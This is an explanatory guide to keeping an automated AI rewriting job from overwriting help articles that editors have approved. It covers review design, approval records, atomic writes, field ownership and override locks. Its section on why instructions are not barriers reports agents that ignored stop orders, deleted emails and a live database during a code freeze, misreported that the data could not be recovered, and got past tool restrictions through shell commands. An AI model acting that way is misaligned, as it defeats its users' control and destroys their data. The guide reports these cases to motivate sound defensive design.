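The simplest protection against automation bias in everyday review is to hide the model's verdict until the editor has recorded her own, as the company did in its 1,000-draft test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they were asked to decide before seeing it. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An editor can easily check an explanation like "The menu in step 3 no longer exists", but not a paragraph on why the article deserves 52 points.

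After the editor decides, the system could save her verdict, then show her what the model flagged and let her revise it. The company would then know what she thought on her own and how often the model's findings changed her mind. If she almost always adopts the model's verdict when they disagree, the company learns little from her final approvals that it didn't already know from the score.

This order also suits a re-review, where the second editor can read the article before seeing the reasons for the flag. That takes a few minutes longer, and she may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

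### Seeded faults

A company can also mix articles with known faults into the review list and count how many the editors catch. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners then learn immediately that it was a test, and those who score too low must take further training.

Seeding can improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar-looking ones, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In all four experiments, the students found more of the rare targets with the extra trials, and false alarms stayed rare. But the benefit depended on how closely the seeded targets resembled the real ones. In the last experiment, detection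 rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the seeded trials, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the letter that appeared in few of them, an increase that could be chance.

If the company plants only spelling mistakes, it should expect its editors to get better at spotting spelling mistakes. It should copy faults that have reached customers, such as a missing deadline or a step that refers to an old menu, and keep changing them so that editors don't learn to recognise the planted ones.

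Seeded items may also make people more suspicious in general. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people labelling images of white blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The labellers also saw images with known answers and got immediate feedback on those. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. For the catalogue, that would mean catching more bad drafts but rejecting more good ones, which is acceptable for an article about chargers but perhaps not for one about changing a profile picture.

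Seeding may need many fakes to improve an editor's attention. Becker and colleagues made one trial in six a known target. At that rate, an editor who reads 48 articles a day, at ten minutes each, would spend more than an hour on fakes. Seeding one article in fifty would take far less time, but may measure her attention without improving it.

Even measuring a catch rate takes a fair number of seeds. If an editor catches 14 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. If the whole team catches 70% of 200 seeds, the range for the team's rate is roughly 63% to 76%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed seeds with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers may use for other purposes.

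The company must make sure that no seeded fault can go live, even if the editor approves it. Anthropic's study handled the equivalent risk by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

### Workload, written reasons and second reviewers

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is a reason to limit how many approvals a person gives in one sitting. It doesn't show what the limit should be for articles, or whether a break restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but again they rely mostly on argument. A company could work out its own limit by comparing how many seeded faults its editors catch in the first and last hours of the day.

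Forcing people to slow down is probably not enough. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a delay before people could answer did not eliminate the effect of rarity. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at didn't help either. An "approve" button that stays grey for two minutes delays the approval, but the editor may not spend that time reviewing.

Only indirect evidence supports asking for written reasons, and much depends on the question. Asking an editor how sure she is has little use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own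 work.

Finding the defect usually took a test aimed at a particular risk. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. It is therefore better to ask editors, "What did you test, and what happened?" An answer such as "Changed the address on the 26th; the old one appeared on that month's invoice" describes a real check, unlike "Looks accurate", which could be written about any article. Editors in a hurry will paste in stock answers, so someone has to read a sample of them.

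For the few articles that could injure someone, the company can pay for a second reviewer. Two editors who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91%, if their mistakes were unrelated and either could reject the article. They would also reject nearly 10% of sound drafts instead of 5%. In practice their mistakes overlap, because both may lack the same fact or expect the article to be fine. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from earlier experiments on whether a second searcher reduces the effect of rarity.

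Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can catch fewer faults than a single reviewer would. If three editors each catch 40% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will catch only about 35%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from students classifying blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes missed more as the groups grew. For the charger article, one well-founded objection should be enough to stop publication, and the second editor should read the article without knowing what the first decided.

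## Recording what was approved, by whom and for how long

The nightly job can act only on what the database contains, however carefully an editor tests the billing article. Suppose the database has a single true-or-false field, "approved". The editor reads the article on 3 March and sets the field to true. A week later, a writer adds a paragraph about changing the payment card. The field is still true, so the job protects a paragraph the editor has never seen.

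A value of false is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody has read the article, that an editor rejected it, or that an editor approved it and later changed her mind. An article that an editor rejected probably shouldn't be live, while one that nobody has read may be fine. The field also doesn't record who set it, so an article that an agent ticked looks the same as one that an editor tested.

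### The fields of an approval record

A company can avoid these errors by storing a short record of each approval. The record for the billing article might look like this:

| Field | Example | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item and exact version | Article 4127, version 7, hash beginning 9c41 | Protecting text that somebody added later |
| Part approved | English text, without the screenshots | Treating a translation or a new image as approved |
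| Reviewer | The editor's name and staff number | Mistaking an agent's tick for a person's decision |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 | Overlooking an approval that is older than the text |
| Standard applied | Help-page checklist, version 4 | Treating a grammar check as a check of the facts |
| Model score shown | 74, shown after she decided | Counting the model's opinion twice |
| Conditions or expiry | Billing page at release 8.2; expires 3 December | Protecting instructions for an old screen |
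| Withdrawal | None | Protecting an article after an editor has changed her mind |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the hash. The system saves the hash of the version the editor approves. Before the nightly job edits the article, the system computes the hash of the current text and compares the two. If they match, the editor approved this exact text. The record can't stop a job that has permission to edit everything, but any lock the company builds can use it to identify which articles to cover.

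The hash should cover everything the editor approved, including any text the article shares with other pages. If it leaves out a standard paragraph on refunds, somebody can rewrite that paragraph without changing the hash of any article that includes it. Optimizely's *Approve sequences*, part of the documentation for a system companies use to run websites, describes another solution in which shared blocks of text go through their own approval.

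The record needs to identify the item as well as the text, because the same words can be right in one place and wrong in another. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a related mistake. Programmers use GitHub to store code and propose changes in "pull requests", which colleagues review. GitHub used to pool approvals from separate requests if they contained the same version of the code and had the same destination. Someone could therefore add a change through a request that nobody had approved. An approval now counts only for the request on which the reviewer gave it. In the catalogue, "Refunds take five days" may be true of card payments and false of bank transfers, so approving it on one page shouldn't approve it on the other.

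It also matters which part of an item the reviewer approved. According to Optimizely's *Content approvals*, each approval applies to one version of a page in one language, so the German page can go live while the French one is still waiting for its first review. Images with no language set are an exception, because any reviewer can approve them. Optimizely's *Approve content* gives the example of Julia, who reviews German pages and can approve a picture that appears only on English pages, which she can't open. The record would correctly name her as the reviewer, although she couldn't have checked the picture in context.

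Optimizely also records which rules applied to each approval. An administrator defines the review steps, and every change to them creates a new version. Approvals that have already started stay on the old version. If a company adds a legal check in June, it can tell which articles went through review without it. The rules may assign a step to a role such as "managers", and Optimizely looks up who has that role only when somebody tries to approve. The record should name the person who approved, because the people in that role may change.

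When an editor withdraws an approval, the system should keep the original entry and add a new one with the date and reason. The company can then work out which articles were protected on any past night. Where the law exempts reviewed text from AI labelling, the record also helps prove that the review came after the last AI edit.

### Approved and published

Most publishing systems already have a "published" flag, but a job that protects every article carrying it may also protect articles that no person has read. Sanity's example pipeline, like the catalogue's, publishes some articles without human review. It fills in a field called "verifiedBy" only when a person approves an article, but it puts reviewed and unreviewed articles in the same "Published" stage.

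This would be a serious mistake in the catalogue, because the job would have to skip the 16,000 unread faulty articles that the model flags.

The "verifiedBy" field is a better test, but it records only who approved the draft, not which version they approved. When Sanity's sample code publishes an article, it looks up the current draft and stops only if the draft changes after that. If a colleague edits the draft between the editor's approval and the lookup, the colleague's text goes live under the editor's approval. The gap is normally short, and Sanity labels the feature as a prerelease. A company that copies the design should still save the draft's revision number at the moment of approval and publish only that revision.

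An article can also be approved before it is published. Optimizely uses "Ready to Publish" for a version that has passed every review and "Published" for the live one. If an editor approves a page on Monday for a product that launches on Friday, the nightly job should leave the page alone all week, even though users can't see it yet.

Keeping the two ideas separate lets a site show one version while another awaits review. Flagged Revisions, an extension to the software behind Wikipedia, can keep the last reviewed version of an article on display until a reviewer accepts the newer edits. German Wikipedia adopted it for all its articles. MediaWiki's manual page, *Flagged Revisions*, notes that no Wikimedia site has installed the extension since 2014 and suggests a simpler alternative, Approved Revs. The idea would suit the catalogue, because the job could draft any number of rewrites without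 changing what customers read. However, a wrong page would also stay up until somebody reviewed its replacement.

Restoring an old version raises a similar problem. Optimizely's *Manage versions of content* explains that if a page requires approval, an editor can't republish an earlier version directly. She has to copy it into a new draft and send that through review, even if a reviewer once approved the same text. This makes sense for a year-old version, which may contain outdated prices, but less sense for undoing a bad rewrite from last night, when speed matters. The company could allow an immediate restore if the old text's hash matches an approval that is still valid.

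### When the text changes

Translation tools have long had to deal with changing text. OASIS's *XLIFF Version 2.2. Part 1* (2025), the specification for a file format they use to exchange work, gives each segment of text one of four states: initial, translated, reviewed or final. This is more informative than a true-or-false flag, but the specification doesn't prescribe a workflow, so "reviewed" may mean a careful comparison with the original or a quick automated check. The state includes no name or date. A tool can add a more detailed sub-state, which it must update or delete whenever it changes the main state. Without that requirement, a label such as "approved by legal" could stay on a sentence that had gone back to the translator.

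Gettext, a free set of tools for translating software, tracks changes in the source text more closely. According to GNU's *Fuzzy Entries*, if the original sentence changes slightly, a program called msgmerge can keep the old translation but mark it "fuzzy", which usually means that a translator should revise it. GNU's *Invoking the msgmerge Program* describes an option that also keeps the earlier source text, so the translator can see what changed.

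This works well for translators but can inconvenience users. Launchpad's *Rosetta Fuzzy Merge*, a proposal for another translation tool, gives the example of someone adding a missing comma to the original. With a fuzzy mark, the translator only has to glance at the old translation instead of starting again. But gettext leaves fuzzy translations out of the finished program, according to Sanjaya's *l10n*, a note in a translation guide for programmers. A French user may therefore see an English sentence until somebody confirms that the comma made no difference. A help article with a stale approval should usually stay online while awaiting re-review, unless it could hurt someone.

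GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a stricter approach. GitHub records the exact set of changes that a reviewer approved, and a project can choose to have it dismiss the approval if anyone alters them. Nobody can then merge the code until someone approves it again. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code between the approval and the merge. A project with many reviewers can choose a milder rule, which keeps the old approvals as long as someone other than the author approves the latest change. GitHub considers dismissal safer for projects worried about people adding unapproved content to approved requests.

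The strict setting can also cancel approvals of work that nobody has touched. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes a team that approves several requests, merges the first and finds that GitHub has dismissed its approvals of all the others. Dismissing them makes some sense because a change that worked yesterday may clash with what a colleague merged this morning. But people who have to reapprove unchanged work all day will probably stop reading it. If the catalogue cancelled every approval whenever the product changed, the editors would have to start again after each release.

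### A misspelling, a price and a new name

Suppose the editor approved version 7 of the billing article, which contains this passage: "To recieve paper invoices, open Account Hub. Each invoice costs $2. Your bank statement will show the name ACCOUNT HUB."

First, a writer changes "recieve" to "receive". The hash no longer matches, but asking the editor to approve one corrected word would waste her time. The company can let her approval carry over to spelling corrections, as long as a program checks which edits qualify. It shouldn't rely on writers to label their own edits as minor, because changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse an instruction. A cautious rule would require that the old word isn't in the dictionary, the new one is, they differ by only a letter or two, and nothing else has changed.

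Correcting "recieve" passes that test. The system then creates a record for version 8 that cites the approval of version 7 and the spelling rule, and keeps the original approval date. The head of the editorial team should sign the spelling rule, so that an identified person has authorized the use of such versions.

Next, the fee is due to rise to $3, and the writer updates the number. The editor's approval is now stale because it covered a page with a $2 fee, and nobody has confirmed the new one. The billing manager is the best person to confirm it. If the system stores approvals by section, he needs to approve only the section on fees, but he should see the whole page in case another sentence gives the cost of a year's invoices. He should approve the change before the fee goes up. Otherwise, if the site keeps displaying the last approved version, customers will read that an invoice costs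 $2 while the company charges them $3.

Finally, the company renames Account Hub "My Billing". As with the earlier renaming, most articles can keep their approvals when the job swaps the name. Each record should identify the replacement and the person who authorised it.

The billing article is harder because both mentions of the name describe text that appears elsewhere. "Open Account Hub" refers to a label on the screen, so the new wording is wrong until the engineers change the menu. The bank statement may keep showing the old name for months, so replacing it in the article could make a true sentence false. The replacement rule should leave button labels, quotations and names in capitals to an editor, who can check the live menu and a recent statement, then approve the correct wording.

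### When only the product changes

If the company raises the fee and nobody edits the article, the hash still matches and the approval looks valid. To catch this, the record needs conditions, such as "Paper invoices cost $2" and "The billing page is at release 8.2". If the system can read the price list and release log, it can mark the approval as stale when either changes. Editors will forget some conditions, so an expiry date helps too.

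The right expiry date depends on how quickly articles go out of date. Suppose, as before, that 3% of articles are faulty when an editor approves them, and that the model catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound articles. If 1% of the remaining sound articles go out of date each month, the share that is faulty after t months is

p = 1 − 0.97 × 0.99^t

With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong once p passes one in nine, or about 11%, which takes just under nine months. If leaving a fault in place is as harmful as overwriting a sound article, the approval is no longer a good enough reason to ignore the flag after that point, so the company should send the article for re-review by then.

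If only 0.1% of articles go out of date each month, as might be true of advice on choosing a strong password, reaching the same point takes about seven years. A single expiry period for the whole catalogue would therefore be too long for some articles and too short for others. The company can estimate the rate for each kind of article by rereading a sample that editors approved a year ago.

### How approval records go wrong

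Some records are wrong from the start because of a default value. Condal (2011) complained in *Undefined default for state attribute* that XLIFF 1.2 didn't define a default state, so a valid file could contain text that might or might not be a translation of the original. OASIS sets the default to "initial" in version 2.2, so a segment doesn't count as reviewed unless somebody marks it. An approval field should likewise default to "not approved". If a company imports old articles and can't tell whether anyone reviewed them, it should mark them "unknown" and treat them as unapproved until it finds out.

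A pipeline can also approve its own work. Flagged Revisions has a setting that automatically marks a trusted user's edit as reviewed if the previous version was reviewed. That may be reasonable for an experienced volunteer, but if a company gave its rewriting job the same right, every rewrite of a reviewed article would count as reviewed. Signs of self-approval are easy to find in the records: the reviewer is a service account or missing, the approval comes within a second of the text's creation, or thousands of approvals appear on the day the company moved its data.

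A different error occurs when somebody duplicates an approved article to make a page for a new product and the software copies the approval along with the text. The company can find these errors by searching for approvals that are older than the version they cover. The search will also find approvals that carried over legitimately, but each of those should refer to the rule that allowed it.

An editor who approves 50 articles in one minute can't have read them. An administrator may also have a good reason to skip the review process. Optimizely lets administrators approve every step at once if they explain why, even for their own requests on a site that otherwise bars self-approval. The record should mark such an approval as forced so that nobody later mistakes the skipped steps for reviews, and the nightly job shouldn't give it the protection of a real review.

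Approval permissions can be too loose even if each approval takes a reasonable time. By default, Optimizely lets people approve their own changes, so a company should check for records that list the same person as author and reviewer. Permission to approve "any language" includes languages the site adds later, so an editor who reads only English and German could approve next year's Japanese pages. Optimizely also advises against assigning large groups to a review step, because people tend to assume that someone else will do the review.

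When an editor leaves, the company should keep her approvals, because her departure doesn't make the articles any worse, and assign the articles to someone who can answer questions about them. It should also look for approvals dated after she left, which suggest that somebody is still using her account. If she left because she had been approving articles without reading them, those articles need to be reviewed again, and the company can find them only if it recorded her name on each approval.

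## Keeping automated jobs from changing approved items

Suppose the nightly job starts at 1 a.m. by listing the unapproved articles it may rewrite, including one about refunds. At 2 a.m. an editor in the company's Sydney office reads the refund article and approves it. At 3 a.m. the job reaches the article and replaces the text. The approval record was correct, but the job had last checked it at 1 a.m., before the editor approved the article.

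If editors approve 60 of the listed articles at random times during a run, the job will overwrite about 30 of them, because on average half the approvals come before the job reaches the article. If each article takes ten minutes to read, that wastes five hours of the editors' time in one night.

### Checking at the moment of writing

The job can avoid this by following a short procedure for each article just before changing it:

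1. Read the text, the revision number and the approval record together.
2. If the article is approved, leave its text alone. Save the proposed wording as a separate candidate and notify a reviewer.
3. If the article isn't approved and the precedence rule allows a rewrite, ask the database to save the new text only if the revision number is still the one from step 1.
4. If the number has changed, discard the rewrite and go back to step 1.

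The comparison in step 3 has to be part of the write itself. If the job looks up the number and then sends an ordinary write, an editor can still approve the article in between. Most databases can compare and write in a single operation, which prevents this.

The revision number has to go up whenever the text or the approval changes. Approving an article doesn't alter its text, so if the number went up only when someone edited the text, it would be the same before and after the Sydney editor's approval, and the job's write would succeed.

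Programmers can undo these protections by having a job retry a failed write with the latest revision number and the same text. The second attempt succeeds and overwrites whatever the editor has just done.

If the job can't read the approval record, perhaps because the database is overloaded, it should treat the article as approved. Yan built a permission system for AI agents on the same principle. If a rule is missing or a request fails, the system prompts the user instead of acting automatically. The job should also leave an article unchanged if its approval is stale, until someone has reviewed it, since most of the text may still be what the editor approved.

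The job needs to record which revision each candidate was based on. If a colleague has changed the article since, the editor needs to see that before she accepts the candidate, or she may undo the colleague's work. The job should also keep only one candidate per article, so that she doesn't return from a two-week holiday to fourteen versions of the same page.

Keeping changes separate helps even when the model doesn't notice its mistake. Zhong and colleagues used the file system that holds changes for review to test agents on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the harmful changes were still waiting for review, so the user could reject them.

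### Other ways to lose an approved article

A company that protects approved work only from being rewritten can still lose it in other ways. The table shows how each could affect the billing article.

| Route | Example | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting | The job replaces the text | The procedure above |
| Deletion | A clean-up job removes pages with few readers | The same procedure, plus a copy that staff can restore |
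| Bulk import | Someone loads last month's spreadsheet over the live catalogue | Send every imported row through the same procedure |
| Template change | A new page design drops the box containing the warning about the 25th | Compare the finished pages before and after |
| Re-ranking | The search engine lists three unread articles above it | Run a fixed set of searches and check where it appears |
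| Source change | The site rebuilds the page from a product list that somebody has shortened | Treat a change to the source as a change to the article |
| Lost approval record | A move to new software leaves the approval blank | Compare the approvals before and after the move |

Rewriting, deletion and import all change the database, so one check in the database can cover all three. Import tools often bypass the publishing software and write to the database directly, so a check in that software wouldn't stop them.

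A new template or ranking doesn't change an article's text, so the article's hash still matches the approval. The company can detect damage from these changes only by checking what customers see. It should find out if a page that used to answer most billing questions has dropped to the fourth screen of search results, though it doesn't have to keep every approved article at the top.

A change to a source can remove many items at once. The AlphaFold Database, a public collection of computer-predicted protein structures, takes its list of proteins from another database, UniProt. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* report that an update to match a newer UniProt release removed 39,324,993 structures, about 18% of the previous total, and added 65,711,653. That removal was planned and affected predictions, but a company that builds its help pages from a product list could lose approved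 articles in the same way when a colleague tidies the list.

### How UniProt protects its reviewed entries

UniProt, a free catalogue of proteins that biologists use worldwide, is much like the help catalogue but far larger. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot* describes Swiss-Prot as the section that people have annotated and reviewed. Its curators evaluate what each entry records about a protein, including any computer predictions. Programs annotate the other section, TrEMBL. In the release of 28 January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, about 350 for every reviewed entry.

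Cheap genome sequencing had filled the unreviewed section with proteins from species that the database already covered well. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced a large reduction. For each species, a program would usually choose one set of proteins as the "reference proteome", or a few sets if the species was very diverse, and UniProt would remove most proteins outside these sets. UniProt exempted all of Swiss-Prot, as well as unreviewed entries with valuable evidence, such as an experiment on the protein's function or a known 3D structure.

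*A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* reports that the new selection increases the number of reference proteomes by 36%, covers 34% more species and reduces the total number of proteins by 43%. UniProt planned to begin the removals in October 2025 and finish them in the first release of 2026, but ELIXIR's webinar notice, *Redefining UniProt reference proteomes and upcoming changes in UniProtKB*, says they will finish after the first half of 2026.

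The reviewed section kept growing, from 573,661 entries in October 2025 (UniProt, 2025) to 576,073 in release 2026_04 of 4 November 2026 (UniProt, 2026). The increase of 2,412 is consistent with the exemption, but it doesn't prove that every reviewed entry survived, because new entries could have offset a few losses. A company that wants to be sure has to compare the lists of entries as well as the totals.

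UniProt also published a list of the proteomes it was going to remove, kept them available in an archive called UniParc, and invited researchers who relied on one to ask for its promotion to reference status. The company could likewise circulate a list of its 80,000 unread articles a month before cleaning them up, and exempt any to which the support team has added notes.

Swiss-Prot's entries are protected from removal, but they change often. In the November release, UniProt updated the protein sequences of only 25 existing entries but revised the annotations of 506,048, or 88% of Swiss-Prot. Annotations include a protein's name, its function and links to other databases.

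Curators can't have reread all of those entries, because that would take 84,000 hours at ten minutes each. The October 2025 release had no revised annotations, which also suggests that the changes arrive in large batches. The release statistics don't divide the revisions by cause, but most were probably bulk updates, in which a program changed something like a standard term or a database link in many entries at once.

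UniProt produces annotations in several ways. *UniProt*, the consortium's overview paper for 2025, describes curators adding findings from the scientific literature by hand, while automatic methods predict information for unreviewed entries. The International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights* adds that researchers can submit annotations under a personal identifier, and that UniProt uses sets of annotation rules and a language model that names proteins. Expasy also lists HAMAP, which combines automated and manual annotation. Curators write a rule for a protein family, and a program applies it to the family's members. An expert's judgement can therefore affect thousands of entries that she hasn't opened.

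### Giving a person and a job different fields

If an article is one block of text, the company has to protect all of it or none of it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, allows finer control. It stores each program's settings as an "object" made of fields, and several people and tools can edit the same object.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) shows what can go wrong with the older way of editing. An engineer's file sets the number of copies of a program to three. When traffic rises, an automatic scaler increases the number to five. The engineer then applies the same file again, perhaps to change something else, and the number drops back to three without warning.

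Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how Kubernetes records a "manager" for each field, normally whoever last set its value. If someone else uses Server-Side Apply to give the field a different value, Kubernetes rejects the request. In LearnKube's example, the error message shows the disputed field and its current manager.

The second writer then has three choices:

- yield, by leaving the field out of the request, so that the first manager keeps it
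- share, by adopting the existing value, after which neither manager can apply a different value without a conflict
- force the change, which replaces the value and removes the field from every other manager's record

Strimzi (2026), from a project that runs messaging software on Kubernetes, describes an example in which two tools work on the same object without undoing each other's changes. The project's own software manages one annotation (a note attached to the object), and the second tool adds another.

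The billing article could work in the same way. The editor would own the sentence "Each invoice costs [fee]", and a pricing job would own the value of [fee]. When the billing manager raises the fee to $3 in the price list, the job updates the number without changing the editor's wording. The system rejects any write from the job that would change the sentence. The editor's approval has to cover this arrangement explicitly, so the record should identify the field that may change and the price list that supplies its value.

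This works only if the editor has split the article into the right fields. Kubernetes treats some lists as a single unit with one manager, and an article stored as one field would also be limited to one manager. If another sentence gives the cost of a year's invoices, that figure needs its own field.

Handing over a field can also cause an error. In an example from Kubernetes, a user wants the automatic scaler to take over setting the number of copies of a program. If she deletes the number from her file before the scaler has claimed the field, Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy, which could overload the program. Similarly, if the editor deletes "$2" before the pricing job has supplied a value, customers may see a blank. The editor should leave the old price in place until the job has taken over.

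Field ownership in Kubernetes is meant to prevent accidental overwriting, but it has gaps that matter for approved work. The conflict check applies only to Server-Side Apply. An ordinary update skips the check and transfers the field to whoever made the update. Any writing method other than Server-Side Apply can also erase the ownership records. Each tool supplies its own manager name, so a badly configured job could use the editor's. In the catalogue, the name should come from the account that logged in.

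Forced writes need particular care because they remove protection as well as change the value. Once a job forces a new sentence into the billing article, it owns that sentence and can change it again the next night without a conflict. Kubernetes strongly recommends that "controllers", programs that adjust objects automatically, always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because they may have no way to resolve a conflict. If the nightly job followed that advice on approved articles, the editors would have no protection. When the job meets a conflict, it can save a candidate instead of forcing the write.

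A forced write can also change more than anyone intended. A post on the project's blog (Kubernetes, 2022) describes a programmer's complaint that the standard command-line tool could force either every conflicting field or none. If the company builds a way to force changes, whoever uses it should have to select the fields one by one, so that correcting a product name doesn't also replace the warning about the 25th.

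### Why an instruction is not a barrier

It would be much simpler to tell the model, "Never change an approved article." Two well-known incidents show why that isn't enough.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), she had told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages anyway. She ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails before she shut it down.

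Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She thinks it failed on her real inbox because that inbox was larger. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, the agent software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and she thinks the summary left out her instruction. The agent later reported that it had saved the instruction to its memory as a "hard rule". That may make the instruction harder to lose, but it is still only text that the model may or may not follow.

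In the other incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing in the live system may change. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

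SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but says the biggest problem was the agent's direct access to live data. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of his app used the same database. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. In its messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

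Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so changes there don't directly alter live data, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

These two cases don't show how often agents ignore instructions. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, and in 56 of them the model didn't follow instructions. In 38 the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the session, as Yue believes hers did (some reports involved both). A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow one that has dropped out of the session.

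Blocking a particular tool isn't enough either. In 77 of the reports, agents could get around the restrictions on their ordinary file tools by using general system commands. Even if the nightly job can't use the "edit article" function, it can change any article if it can still send commands to the database.

The nightly job has to work on live articles, so the company can't give it a separate database, as Replit did. Instead, it can give the job an account that can read articles and save candidates but can't change published text. A small program with no model in it then carries out the four steps and makes any permitted change. If the model loses its instructions, the worst it can do to an approved article is propose a bad candidate. The safety test that hides dangerous articles needs a separate permission that lets it hide a page but not edit it.

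### Tests before launch

The company should test all of this on a full copy of the catalogue before running the job on the real one. A sample of fifty articles could mislead the company, as the small inbox misled Yue.

The timing problem is easiest to test by causing it deliberately, because waiting for a chance collision could take months. A tester pauses the job after it has read an unapproved article, approves the article without changing its text, and lets the job continue. The database should reject the write, and the job should start again, find the approval and save a candidate. The tester then repeats the test, editing the article instead of approving it.

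Next, someone should try to change an approved test article by every route in the table, using the real jobs' accounts. For the model, the most revealing test is to replace its normal instructions with "Rewrite every article, including approved ones." If any approved text changes, the protection depended on the instructions. Disconnecting the approval records during a run shows whether the job leaves articles alone when it can't check whether they're approved.

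The tester should also measure how long the job takes to stop. A job that processes 100,000 articles in six hours handles about 280 a minute, so if the stop command takes five minutes to work, the job will process another 1,400.

After a complete run, the company can compare the finished pages of all 20,000 approved articles with copies saved beforehand, matching them by article number. Only fields that belong to a job, such as the fee, should differ. The company should also check that some unapproved articles have changed and some candidates are waiting for review, because a job that crashed at the start could pass every other test.

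The last thing to test is recovery. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, at least some data was permanently lost. A tester should delete an approved article, restore it, and check that its approval record and translations came back too. If the text returns without its approval, the next night's job will treat the article as unreviewed.

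## Giving operators control without losing approved work

Those protections stop the nightly job from changing approved articles, but the operator has to put the product's new name on all 20,000 of them by Monday. Someone has to be able to override the protections, and the editors want to know who can do that and when.

### What operators and editors need

Some faults affect many articles at once. Suppose the company gives up a support phone number that appears in 900 approved articles, and a fraudster takes it over. Reviewing the articles at ten minutes each would take 150 hours, and customers would keep calling the fraudster until the number was removed. Legal deadlines can be just as tight. A regulator might order the company to withdraw a claim by Friday while the editor who approved it is on holiday. Locking approved articles also preserves their mistakes. By the earlier estimate, about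 600 of the 20,000 approved articles are faulty, and the lock protects those too.

Editors have an equally good case for keeping their approved text. An editor spends ten minutes testing a page because she expects her decision to hold. If someone replaces her text overnight without telling her, she can't object and is unlikely to find out, because she can't reread hundreds of old pages every morning. Her name may still be on the record, so she may get complaints about a sentence she never saw. After this happens a few times, she has little reason to test the next page properly. The company then loses more than the overwritten pages, because the precedence rule depends on careful approvals.

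The principle that a person's approval outranks a model's score can't settle a dispute between an editor and an operator, because both are people. The company has to decide what each has authority over. Like the ruling of Raz's arbitrator, an editor's approval settles the matters she was supposed to consider, such as whether the steps work and the text is clear. It doesn't cover later changes, such as a new product name or a phone number that now belongs to someone else, so the operator can act on those without contradicting her.

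An operator may want to rewrite 480 approved articles because the model scored them badly. If the operator hasn't read them, the score is still overriding the editors' approval, even though a person gave the order. It helps to ask whether the operator has a reason that would hold without the score, such as a number in the articles that belongs to a fraudster. The fact that they all scored under 60 is not enough.

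### A warning, a lock with a key and a lock without one

The weakest protection is a warning that lets the change go ahead. On GitHub, a project can protect a branch (a line of versions of its code) with rules such as a required review. Administrators could once bypass these rules without seeing any notice that they had. GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023) announced that people would see a list of the rules they had bypassed, but only after sending the change. A few weeks later, GitHub (2023) added a notice before people save an edit on its website, and made saving to a separate branch the default.

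A warning helps an operator who is about to make a mistake, but it is no use when a job runs unattended. It also doesn't reach the editor whose work is about to change.

A stronger protection is a lock that authorised staff can open. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two locks for files in Amazon S3, an online storage service. The weaker one, governance mode, stops most users from deleting or overwriting a protected version of a file until a set date. Someone with a special permission can still delete or overwrite it, but they must state in the request that they are bypassing the lock.

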